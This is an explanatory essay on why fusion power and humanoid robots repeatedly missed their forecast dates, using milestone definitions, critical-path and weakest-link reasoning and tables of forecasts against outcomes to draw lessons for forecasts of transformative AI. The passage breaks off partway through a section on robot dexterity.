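# Why fusion power and humanoid robots arrived later than forecast, and what critical-path and weakest-link arguments imply for AI forecasts

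## What it means for a technology to be late

Controlled nuclear fusion is the attempt to get usable energy from a machine that joins light atomic nuclei, the reaction that powers the sun. A general-purpose humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine that can do many kinds of work in ordinary homes and workplaces. Engineers have pursued both for decades, but no power company sells fusion electricity and no humanoid robot can reliably run a household.

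Both fields have made real progress, but their delivery dates have kept slipping. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), modern fusion machines burn far hotter and for far longer than the early ones. Two-legged robots can now run, jump and recover from a push. Michael Barnard, a consultant who compared the two histories in CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robots Keep Slipping Into the Future, Much Like Fusion*, thinks that each generation of machines solves some problems and uncovers harder ones.

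A physicist with sixty years in fusion research recalled in Physics Today the field's joke that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. The joke may be a little unfair. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* couldn't trace its origin but found one estimate of fifty years from the 1960s and another of twenty-five to thirty years from 1986. Both point to roughly the 2010s, so on this thin evidence the forecasters missed a date that had not changed for two decades. The physicist adds that people once told the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use, so a run of missed dates is weak evidence that a technology will never arrive.

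### Late for what?

A technology is late when it reaches a particular milestone later than forecast. The milestone may be a laboratory proof, a working prototype, a product on sale or wide use, and a technology can reach one of these on time and another decades late.

Helion, an American fusion company with a contract to supply Microsoft, shows how changing a milestone can affect whether a project counts as late. The company used to predict on its website that Orion, its first commercial plant, would begin producing electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported that Helion had removed the prediction. The site now says the plant will begin "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the phrase, and an executive has conceded that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Helion also changed the goal for an earlier prototype, Polaris.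 It first promised that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which any amount would satisfy. Helion's explanation is that the industry had never defined "net electricity" well. Polaris is about two years late by its original goal. Orion is still on schedule by the new wording, which keeps the 2028 date but changes the milestone.

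Engineers use readiness scales to distinguish the stages of a technology's development. *What is the TRL?*, from IEA Advanced Fuel Cells TCP, describes a scale with eleven levels, from a first idea to predictable market growth. Five levels are enough for comparing forecasts, and fusion is at the lowest of the five.

1. Proof of principle: a laboratory shows that the effect works. Fusion got here in 2022, when the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, released more fusion energy from a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to the target. It remains the only machine to have done this, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a blog post from the developer Commonwealth Fusion Systems.
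2. Prototype: one complete machine does the whole job, if only briefly. For a power plant the job is net electricity, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fifth step on the path to fusion energy* counts no machine anywhere that has managed it.
3. First product: a customer pays for the output. Orion is meant to be this. Commonwealth's own candidate is a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, which, according to CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon*, the company hopes to have on the grid by the 2030s.
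4. Competitive product: customers choose it on price and reliability over the alternatives. Fusion has not reached this rung, and it may prove a hard one even with a working reactor in hand. John Holdren, a physicist and former White House science adviser, writes in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that every study of fusion costs he took part in found it a great challenge to undercut power from existing nuclear fission.
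5. Wide use: the technology becomes an ordinary part of the economy. For fusion that would mean supplying a substantial share of the world's energy, and today it supplies none.

Whether fusion has reached even the first milestone, "scientific feasibility", depends on how that milestone is defined. The usual measure, energy gain or Q, divides the fusion energy released by the energy delivered to the fuel, which leaves out most of what the facility itself consumes. The NIF result meets the milestone by that measure. Holdren, in the January 2026 update of his essay, counts the electricity going into the whole machine and holds that nearly seventy years of work have not yet reached scientific feasibility. By his reckoning, the best NIF shot, in April 2025, would have yielded about an eightieth of the electricity it used.

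The steps from experiment to power plant also vary in size. The Joint European Torus, a large experiment in Britain, produced a record 69 megajoules just before it closed, while a plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would have to produce 86 million megajoules every day, by the figures in Physics World. Components and the integrated system also mature at different speeds, which is why the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, wants planners to rate their maturity separately. Commonwealth has tested thirteen of its main magnets with consistent results, Shankland reports, but nobody has run the plant they are for.

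Whether humanoid robots have "arrived" is similarly debatable. Tesla began early production of its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in October 2026, but Elon Musk now expects to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

Many forecasts predict that a milestone will be reached if some condition is met, such as funding. In 1980 the United States Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration fusion reactor by 2000. The government never allocated the money, as IFP notes, and the reactor was not built. It seems a stretch to count the missed date as an error about physics.

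### Two ways to date a technology

Forecasters mostly get their dates in one of two ways. The first, trend extrapolation, takes a long-measured quantity and extends its past growth to the level the milestone needs. For fusion, a natural choice is the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and the time the machine holds it together. Enthusiasts like to plot it beside Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip roughly every two years, and on that graph the triple product has grown at least as fast.

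IFP makes a good case that the comparison is misleading. Doubling every two years is impressive for a product that already works, but slow for one that barely works, since it will still barely work after one doubling. Edison's carbon-thread bulb lasted 14.5 hours in 1879, and within a year some of his bulbs lasted nearly 1,400 hours. Marconi went from sending a radio signal about 30 feet to sending one across the Atlantic in seven years. Fusion never improved that quickly, and its progress flattened in the early 2000s. A trend line also shows only what is plotted, so the triple product can rise for decades without anyone learning how to keep the reactor's walls intact.

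The alternative, which Holdren uses, is to list the remaining steps and add up the time they need. His list includes structural materials that survive neutron bombardment, a way to breed the scarce fuel tritium inside the reactor, and equipment that can run continuously under conditions it now withstands for seconds. On this basis, he is willing to bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. Enlit World also relays a report that developers have not yet extensively designed the systems for continuous fuel supply, energy capture and conversion to electricity.

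A list of the steps a technology needs can leave out steps that nobody has thought of. Lyman Spitzer, who founded the fusion programme at Princeton in the early 1950s, planned three machines of growing size and hoped to have what amounted to a prototype reactor running within a decade. His first machine showed that hot plasma, the electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, did not behave as his theory assumed, and fusion turned out to need many more steps than he had listed. A list can also include steps that may prove unnecessary. Physicists long expected to need a gigantic machine to get a large energy gain, until better superconducting magnets allowed Commonwealth to design a much smaller one. That design is still unproven because the company has yet to switch the machine on.

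The two methods can give very different dates for the same milestone. In forecasts of AI they often do.

### Waiting for a step, and failing at a part

Two ideas recur in explanations of why the dates slip. People often run them together.

A builder cannot raise the walls of a house until the foundations have set, or put on the roof until the walls stand, but a joiner can make the kitchen cupboards in the meantime. If the foundations take three weeks longer than planned, the family moves in three weeks late. If the cupboards take three weeks longer, the family may lose no time, because the cupboards would only have sat in a warehouse. The foundations, walls and roof are necessary steps, meaning that the builder cannot reach the milestone by the chosen design without them. Together they form the critical path, the longest chain of necessary steps that must follow one another. The length of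 this path sets the earliest finishing date, so paying the joiner double would not bring that date forward.

One missing part can hold up a robot even when everything else is ready, as Tesla found on a small scale when China restricted exports of the magnets used in electric motors. Musk said the restrictions delayed Optimus by two or three months and left Tesla with "robots with no arms," in an interview reported in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*.

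Doing development steps in parallel saves time only where no step needs another's result. In 2022 the White House proposed this approach for fusion, with a ten-year plan to carry out in parallel the steps that normally follow one another. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) harshly criticized the plan. Some steps in fusion do depend on others. According to Physics World, many of the technologies a power plant requires still need testing in a fusion environment, so someone must first build a machine that provides one.

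The other idea is the weakest link, the component or task whose poor performance limits a whole machine or economy however good the rest becomes. Economists have built a family of models on this idea. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that one of them is named after the O-ring, the gasket involved in the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In humanoid robots, the weakest link is currently the hand, and better legs will not help a robot that cannot hold objects reliably. The fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear. Musk agreed on Tesla's October earnings call that the hand was the main hardware problem.

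The critical path determines when a technology is finished, and the weakest link limits how well it performs. A builder can finish a house on schedule with a leaking roof, or design a perfect roof and wait a year for the tiles. The two overlap when repairing a weak part takes longer than everything else, because the repair then sets the completion date. Musk's use of "weakest link" shows how easy it is to confuse the two. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports him as saying that output of a robot with about ten thousand parts depends on the weakest link in the supply chain. He was describing how many robots the factory can ship, whereas the trouble with the hand limits what each robot can do after delivery.

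### Four explanations, and the question for AI

Writers on fusion and robots offer four main explanations for the delays. The first is the critical path, a long chain of necessary steps that nobody could speed up. The second is the weakest link, a single poor component that held back otherwise good machines. The third is a shortage of money and of different routes to the same goal. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, says in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history governments funded fusion "at a sub-critical level". The fourth is the forecasters themselves, who are optimists by temperament or have reasons to sound optimistic. Neuhauser observes, for example, that Helion's bold dates helped it raise $1.5 billion.

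More than one of these explanations can be true of the same delay, but it matters which contributed most, because they have very different implications for AI. If lack of money delayed fusion, its history holds little warning for an industry with abundant investment. If the cause was a chain of slow steps, the question is which steps in AI development nobody can speed up. If the cause was a weak link, forecasters need to look at whatever AI systems do worst, however well they do the rest. Forecaster bias is a problem in every field, including AI.

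AI forecasts also need a specific milestone. AI products are already on sale and widely used, so they are much further along than fusion. The disputed forecasts are about transformative AI or a singularity. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A singularity is a more extreme forecast, a period in which machines improve machines so fast that ordinary methods can't predict progress.

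Economists disagree about whether weak links rule out runaway growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that needs human checking would hold back the rest. But the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes a model in which runaway growth remains possible despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

AI does seem to differ from fusion and humanoid robots in one way, because AI systems can already write some of the code that goes into their successors. A better fusion reactor does not design the next one, and a robot with bad hands cannot build itself good ones. The histories of fusion and robots can help to answer whether this makes transformative AI a different kind of case or just another technology whose forecasters have left out necessary steps.

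## Controlled fusion: what was forecast and what was achieved

Atomic nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other until they almost touch. They fuse only when they collide very hard, and even then most of them bounce off. A fusion machine has to keep its fuel hot enough that the nuclei move fast and dense enough that they meet often, for long enough that a useful number of them fuse. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, which would melt any container it touched and cool down, so most machines hold it away from the walls with magnetic fields. Laser machines like NIF instead crush a fuel pellet so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. Most designs burn a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because no other fuel fuses nearly as easily.

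The triple product is temperature times density times confinement time. Neither it nor the energy gain, Q, includes the electricity used by the rest of the installation, which can be substantial. In late 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET) averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, a Q of about a third. According to Holdren's Belfer Center note, the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, roughly 70 times the 7 megawatts or so that its fusion power would have generated.

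The same sum is sobering for ITER, the huge international reactor under construction in southern France. Its goal is a Q of 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. At Holdren's conversion rates, which are generous, 500 megawatts of fusion power would make about 290 megawatts of electricity. So even if ITER works exactly as its designers intend, it would probably not quite cover its own consumption. (It has no generator, so nobody will find out directly.)

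### Forecasts and outcomes

Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted at a United Nations conference in 1955 that fusion would supply electricity within a couple of decades. According to Modern Power Systems, when a reporter asked him a couple of years later how much longer it would take, he replied, "Twenty minus two." Many later forecasters did not shorten their estimates to account for the time that had passed. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprinted a February 1968 item in which a researcher promised "power within 30 years" and said full-scale development might start within five.

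Most of the other dates in the table come from IFP and from Fumento (2017), a sceptical essay on the field in *State of the Union*. These two sources differ by a few years on the original schedules of ITER and NIF, and World Nuclear News gives another date for ITER, so some entries are ranges.

| Forecast | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer, early 1950s: the Model C machine, in essence a prototype reactor | early 1960s | Model C reached about a hundredth of its planned temperature |
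| Bhabha, 1955: electricity from fusion | about 1975 | None |
| Science News item, 1968: power | about 1998 | None; the largest American tokamak had just closed |
| Robert Hirsch, head of the US programme from 1972: breakeven (Q of 1) | early 1980s | No magnetic machine has reached it; a laser did in 2022 |
| US Congress, 1980: a demonstration plant | 2000 | The money never came and nobody built it |
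| ITER, first design of 1997: completion | 2008 | The partners dropped this design for a smaller one |
| ITER, second design: start of operation | 2016 to 2020, then 2025 | Now 2034 |
| NIF: completion | 2002 or 2003 | 2009 |
| NIF: ignition (more fusion energy than laser energy) | 2010, then 2012 | December 2022 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014: a working compact reactor | about 2024 | None |

The forecasts in the table were missed for different reasons. Bhabha and Spitzer were wrong about the physics, Congress did not provide the money, and politics and faulty parts have delayed ITER. NIF was finished about seven years late, which is bad but not unusual for a large public project, and its physicists then needed another thirteen years to achieve ignition.

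### What went wrong

Spitzer's optimism was reasonable at the time. Physicists had gone from discovering nuclear fission to running a reactor in four years, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three. The first of Spitzer's three machines, Model A, was to show that a magnetic field could hold a plasma, and the last, Model C, was to reach 100 million degrees. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible.

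Spitzer's calculations treated the plasma as independent particles, each moving along a magnetic field line. Real plasma behaves more like a turbulent fluid, in which a small ripple can grow until the plasma escapes the field, which physicists call an instability. Model A reached about half its intended temperature and lost its plasma far sooner than Spitzer had calculated. Model B reached a million degrees, but its plasma still leaked, as it did in other American designs. The hotter the plasma got, the faster it seemed to escape, which was worrying because fusion machines needed plasma a hundred times hotter.

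It was also hard to tell whether a machine was working. In the winter of 1957–58, British scientists announced that ZETA, a machine that squeezed plasma with an electric current, had achieved fusion. Its director, Sir John Cockcroft, said he was ninety percent certain, according to Fumento. The team withdrew the claim within months because they had mistaken a few stray fast particles for a hot plasma. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their fusion work, which revealed that none of them had solved the problem.

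Researchers went back to theory for much of the 1960s. They discovered more kinds of instability, and they could often explain why plasma leaked but not how to stop it. Harold Furth, a plasma physicist quoted by IFP, said of his colleagues' machines that "they turned them on and they didn't work worth a damn."

The Soviet tokamak, which most Western physicists had dismissed as cumbersome, revived fusion research. It confines plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber using two magnetic fields, one from coils around the outside and one from a strong current running through the plasma. In 1968 the Soviets reported heating a plasma to 10 million degrees and holding it for up to a fiftieth of a second. Model C had reached a million degrees and a thousandth of a second. After ZETA, many foreigners assumed that the Soviets had also been misled by stray particles, so the Soviets invited a British team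 to bring a new laser thermometer to Moscow. The team confirmed the result in 1969. By 1972 seventeen tokamaks were under construction outside the Soviet Union.

Nobody fully understood why tokamaks worked so well. Engineers relied on rules of thumb drawn from many machines, chiefly that bigger was better, since doubling the radius might quadruple the confinement time. Hirsch, who said he had not joined the programme to do plasma physics for its own sake, pushed for a very large machine at Princeton, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR). It started up in 1982, followed by JET six months later and Japan's JT-60 in 1985. All three aimed for breakeven or its equivalent, but none reached it in the 1980s.

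Tokamaks did improve, sometimes by luck. German researchers accidentally discovered a better mode of confinement in 1982, and in 1986 the TFTR team doubled their confinement time by cleaning the vessel unusually well. But JT-60 could not achieve the German mode, for reasons its operators didn't understand, and they eventually had to rebuild it. TFTR reached the density, temperature and confinement time that fusion needs, but never all at once. Hirsch himself gave up on the design, calling the tokamak a probably impractical reactor in 1985 and predicting thirty years later that it would almost certainly fail commercially.

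The next step was a burning plasma, one that gets more than half of its heat from its own fusion reactions. Only a fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma, because neutrons carry the rest out through the magnetic field. Q therefore has to pass 5 before fusion heats the plasma more than outside sources do. In JET's best shot, in 1997, fusion supplied about 12% of the plasma's heat by this arithmetic. At a Q of 10, fusion would supply two thirds of the heat in ITER's plasma.

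In 1976, American planners had mapped out the machines needed for fusion power, with a timetable for each of several levels of funding. Then oil prices fell by almost 70% between 1981 and 1986, and governments lost interest in fusion. The Livermore laboratory in California mothballed a large magnetic fusion machine the day after finishing it, and never ran an experiment on it. Three proposed successors to TFTR, the later ones smaller and cheaper, were abandoned in 1990, 1991 and 1996.

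ITER was left as the main way forward, and it moved slowly with many governments in charge. Japan asked for a three-year delay, the United States left in 1998 and came back in 2003, and the partners cut the design to a third of its original fusion power. JET first ran in 1983, and ITER will start fifty-one years later if it keeps to its present schedule. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, thinks this slow turnover separates fusion from electric rocket propulsion, where engineers could build a thruster, test it and quickly build another. He works for a company that wants to make fusion machines smaller, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the dates support it.

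### The record in numbers

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the published results of fusion experiments since the early days. The triple product climbed steeply for decades and then levelled off. TFTR set the tokamak record in 1996 and still holds it.

That record is less impressive than it looks because it depended on temperatures above the useful range. A machine can trade density against confinement time without changing its energy gain, but it can't trade either for temperature in the same way. The useful range for deuterium and tritium is roughly 120 to 350 million degrees, and TFTR set its record with ions hotter than 460 million degrees. A year later, JET had a lower triple product but reached the highest Q of any tokamak. Fuel can also be too cold. The MagLIF experiment at Sandia National Laboratories has a triple product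 that would be about enough for breakeven in a hot tokamak plasma, but its fuel reached only about 30 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to look closely at the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

For machines near breakeven, Q itself is the better measure. The values below are for fusion energy that the machines really released.

| Machine and date | Q |
|---|---|
| TFTR, 1994 | 0.3 |
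| JET, 1997 | 0.67 |
| JET, 2021 | 0.33 |
| JET, 2023 | 0.37 |
| NIF, December 2022 | 1.5 |
| NIF, best result announced by May 2024 | about 2.4 |
| NIF, April 2025 | 4.13 |

Some histories credit JET and JT-60 with Q values above 1 in the 1990s, but those values are estimates, based on shots without tritium, of what the machines would have produced with it. No tokamak has exceeded the Q reached in 1997. JET's two later campaigns fell short of it, but their purpose was to sustain fusion for longer and rehearse for ITER, and they set records for total energy.

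NIF is the exception to the plateau. It first crossed breakeven on 5 December 2022 and had done so eight times by May 2025, with a highest gain nearly three times that of the first. The triple product does not reflect this progress. In the best shots, the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product, so Wurzel and Hsu end NIF's curve in 2021.

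Pessimists about NIF were wrong too. In a 2016 report, the US Department of Energy said the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its existing configuration, not when. A writer in IEEE Spectrum had already called it the "fattest white elephant of all time". NIF reached ignition in 2022, so the table of forecasts is not proof that fusion physicists never achieve their goals.

Even in its good decades, fusion grew slowly by the standard IFP applies to young technologies. IFP's most telling example is nuclear fission. The first reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and by 1954 submarine reactors produced ten million watts, an increase by a factor of twenty million in twelve years. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 64.

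The comparison is a little unfair to fusion. The first fission reactor already had a self-sustaining chain reaction, so engineers mostly had to learn how to run it safely at higher power, whereas fusion researchers had no working reaction to scale up. IFP similarly concedes that Marconi and Edison built on decades of other people's research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to work out the physics of hot plasma as they went. The need to do this research explains the slow pace, but a forecaster in 1955 still needed to allow for it.

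### What a power plant still lacks

A power plant needs a good deal more than NIF has shown. For a plant that burns deuterium and tritium the main gaps are these:

- A burning plasma that lasts. No tokamak has produced one at all. JET's record shot lasted six seconds and ITER's target is at least 400 seconds, while a power plant would have to keep going for most of the year.
- A supply of tritium. There is almost none in nature, and today's stock comes from fission reactors. A fusion plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Tritium is radioactive and, being hydrogen, escapes easily.
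- Materials that survive the neutrons. These carry 80% of the energy, weaken most structural materials quickly and make steel and most other metals intensely radioactive. Holdren thinks operators may have to replace parts so often that the plant could never pay.
- Heat extraction. The blanket that breeds the tritium also has to catch the neutrons' energy and pass it on as heat. Holdren doubts that a plant could turn more than half of that energy into electricity. ITER has no turbine, so some other machine will have to be the first to test the whole chain.
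- Availability, meaning the share of the time a plant actually runs. Wear shortens it, and so does maintenance around radioactive parts.

According to Holdren's Belfer Center note, the widest gap for laser fusion is in the last item. NIF fires twice a day at best, and a power plant would have to fire about ten times a second, over 400,000 times as often. The fuel pellets cost about $10,000 each when Holdren last checked, and would have to cost a few cents.

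NIF exists mainly for nuclear weapons research, and its builders had no reason to make it fire quickly or cheaply, so the ratios partly reflect how little anyone has tried. Holdren also admits that he has not followed fusion closely since he left the White House in January 2017, so his numbers may be out of date. His list has held up better, since none of the announcements of 2026 includes a claim that a machine has bred its own fuel or run for long under the neutron bombardment of a power plant.

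A few companies hope to avoid the neutrons and the tritium by using other fuels. That would leave fewer engineering problems to solve, but those fuels need a hotter and better-confined plasma than anyone has yet achieved, even with deuterium-tritium, the easiest fuel to fuse.

### The position at the end of 2026

ITER's assembly is going well by the project's recent standards and is about six months ahead of schedule. On 25 and 26 November, engineers lowered the seventh of nine segments of the reactor's core into place, with 48 millimetres to spare at the tightest point between its neighbours. Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that the segment weighs about 1,100 tonnes and swayed by 10 to 15 millimetres on the way down. The last two segments should follow by the middle of 2027.

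This schedule dates from 2024, however, and already accounts for the previous delay. In July 2023 engineers had to remove an installed segment because its edges were too misshapen to weld and its cooling pipes had cracked. Repairing the edges took three years, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Experiments with hydrogen and deuterium are now due to begin in 2034, the magnets should reach full energy in 2036, and experiments with tritium, which is needed for a Q of 10, should begin in 2039. The 2016 plan scheduled the tritium experiments for 2035.

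Private companies promise to be much quicker. Helion's contract with Microsoft requires its Orion plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, though Neuhauser could not establish whether the contract obliges the plant to supply any electricity by then. In February 2026 Helion reported measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and a temperature of 150 million degrees in its prototype, Polaris, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*, but neither result amounts to producing net electricity.

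Two physicists published papers in 2026 that challenge central parts of Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". He describes himself as a pessimist about every fusion company. Karl Lackner questioned a more specific assumption, that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover energy from each pulse far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and that it can do so before the nuclei cool.

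A remark by Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, suggests that a fusion system would have little surplus electricity to sell. UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment* quotes him as saying that existing power electronics lose 5 to 10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving the loss could double a fusion system's output. If saving 2.5 to 5% of the electricity doubles the surplus, the surplus must now be only about 2.5 to 5%. A small shortfall anywhere else would eliminate it. Kirtley expects the better electronics to arrive too late for Orion's launch.

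Despite this, investors have kept putting money into fusion. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reported that Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round a week after Neuhauser's report, bringing the round to $500 million. Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. It also reports a warning from Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, that no fusion plant will be connected to the grid in the next five to ten years. Becoulet is hardly neutral, since he works for the slow public project that the companies hope to overtake. But some people inside the industry also fear that confidence will collapse if the companies don't deliver what they promised.

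The best early test will be SPARC, the compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts. Its designers aim for a Q above 10. A company founder said in September that SPARC was nearly complete and would be switched on in 2027, with the first power plant on the grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura*, 2026). Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, so a lack of money would be an unconvincing explanation for a delay.

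Commonwealth Fusion Systems also aims to pass a Q of 1 in 2027, the same year it switches SPARC on, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*. JET took fourteen years to get from first plasma to its record Q, and NIF took thirteen to get from completion to ignition. SPARC's designers know far more about plasma than JET's did, and breakeven is well below the Q they eventually expect. Even so, reaching breakeven within months of first plasma would be a much faster start than any earlier big machine made.

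## Humanoid robots: what was forecast and what they can do

More than fifty years ago, robot builders had a humanoid that could walk and grip things, but they have struggled to make such machines useful.

Waseda University in Tokyo finished WABOT-1 in 1973. The robot walked slowly on two legs, picked up objects with hands that had touch sensors, and held simple conversations in Japanese. Its makers estimated that it had the mental ability of an eighteen-month-old child. Honda began developing walking machines in the late 1980s and unveiled ASIMO, a robot about as tall as a child, in 2000. ASIMO could climb stairs and later run, but Honda stopped developing it in 2018 without turning it into a household product. Sony built a small humanoid in 2003 but never sold one, according to Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

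Rodney Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, first at MIT and then at Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. He still has a 1998 slide with much the same sales pitch that companies use today, that a machine shaped like a person can take over a person's job without rebuilding the workplace.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested that idea in public in June 2015. The Fukushima nuclear accident had shown the need for machines that could work where people could not, so the DARPA Robotics Challenge gave each robot an hour to finish eight jobs: drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators helped remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight jobs, and many of the robots fell over.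 The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 45 minutes with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels when it didn't need to walk.

### Promises and deliveries, 2021 to 2026

Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021 with a dancer in a robot costume, and had a working prototype a year later. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's CEO Elon Musk returns to rally his troops*, reported that Elon Musk hoped to build 50,000 robots in 2026. For 2025 he wanted 5,000 and said that even 2,500 would be an achievement, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla plans production of 5,000 Optimus robots* (2025). Two months earlier, he had promised 10,000 for 2025.

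In January 2026 Musk spoke of "several hundred units", according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*, so Tesla seems to have fallen far short of even the half legion. *Tesla Aktie*, a German investors' preview of the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, complained that Tesla had announced factories for millions of robots but had still not said how many it had built or delivered.

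The table compares Tesla's promises with those of some competitors. The entries for Figure, Agility and 1X, along with Unitree's price and 2025 sales, come from IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, a rather promotional ranking.

| Company | Promise or plan | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 10,000 robots in 2025, later 5,000 | "Several hundred units" by January 2026 |
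| Tesla | 50,000 robots in 2026 | No published count by early December |
| Tesla | Optimus 3 unveiled by March 2026 | Postponed on the last day of March |
| Tesla | Production at Fremont from July or August 2026 | Tesla announced the start in October |
| Tesla | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Still open |
| Figure | A factory for 12,000 robots a year | An 11-month trial at a BMW plant |
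| Agility | Robots for warehouses | Robots at work for Amazon and GXO, a logistics company |
| 1X | A home robot for $20,000, or $499 a month | Pre-orders |
| Unitree | A humanoid for $13,500 | 4,200 robots in 2025, then 5,900 to just over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 |

Vogt (2026), in *Tesla-Aktie*, reported the March postponement, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reported the weekly target. Twenty thousand a week is about a million a year, the full planned capacity of the Fremont line. At the December meeting, Musk said he expected a useful robot to be made at scale around the last quarter of 2027. He also warned that making Optimus at scale was much harder than building prototypes, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

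Chinese companies have shipped far more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three incompatible counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted 19,100 robots worldwide and another just over 22,000, while a Chinese industry group claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that IDC, a third research firm, counted nearly 25,000. All three research firms found that shipments had at least tripled in a year.

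Humanoids are hard to count partly because companies define them differently. Agibot, the market leader, includes models with a human-like torso on wheels. Unitree objects that a robot on wheels is not a humanoid, and says it has built 18,000 two-legged ones.

### What the delivered robots do

Most of these robots do not do the jobs they are marketed for. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) breaks down the 22,000 robots by use. Entertainment and shows accounted for 33.6%, research and data collection (including recording movements to train other robots) for 27%, guiding visitors in public places for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. On these figures, fewer than 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses worldwide in six months.

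The firm that counted 19,100 seems to contradict this, but the two firms may well agree about the robots and differ only on whether entertainment is a commercial use. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's founder as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. In the other firm's breakdown, entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%.

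Some humanoids do factory work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW is now expanding the trials in Europe. Investors still fund much of the industry's development. Agility has raised $641 million, and investors valued Figure at $39 billion in 2025.

Household use is further off. One chief executive has predicted that 10% of American households will have a humanoid by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. The firm that WAM cites expects worldwide shipments to reach only half a million by then.

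### Why walking came before hands

A robot that can run and dance but struggles with a shirt button seems odd because people find buttons easier than backflips. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Roboticists now call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which had spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, and very little time on abstract reasoning. People use the older skills without noticing how hard they are, so they are bad at judging which skills will be hard for a machine.

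Moravec's paradox doesn't explain why robots could walk well before they could use their hands well, since both skills are evolutionarily old. The order has more to do with how much information a controller needs for each skill.

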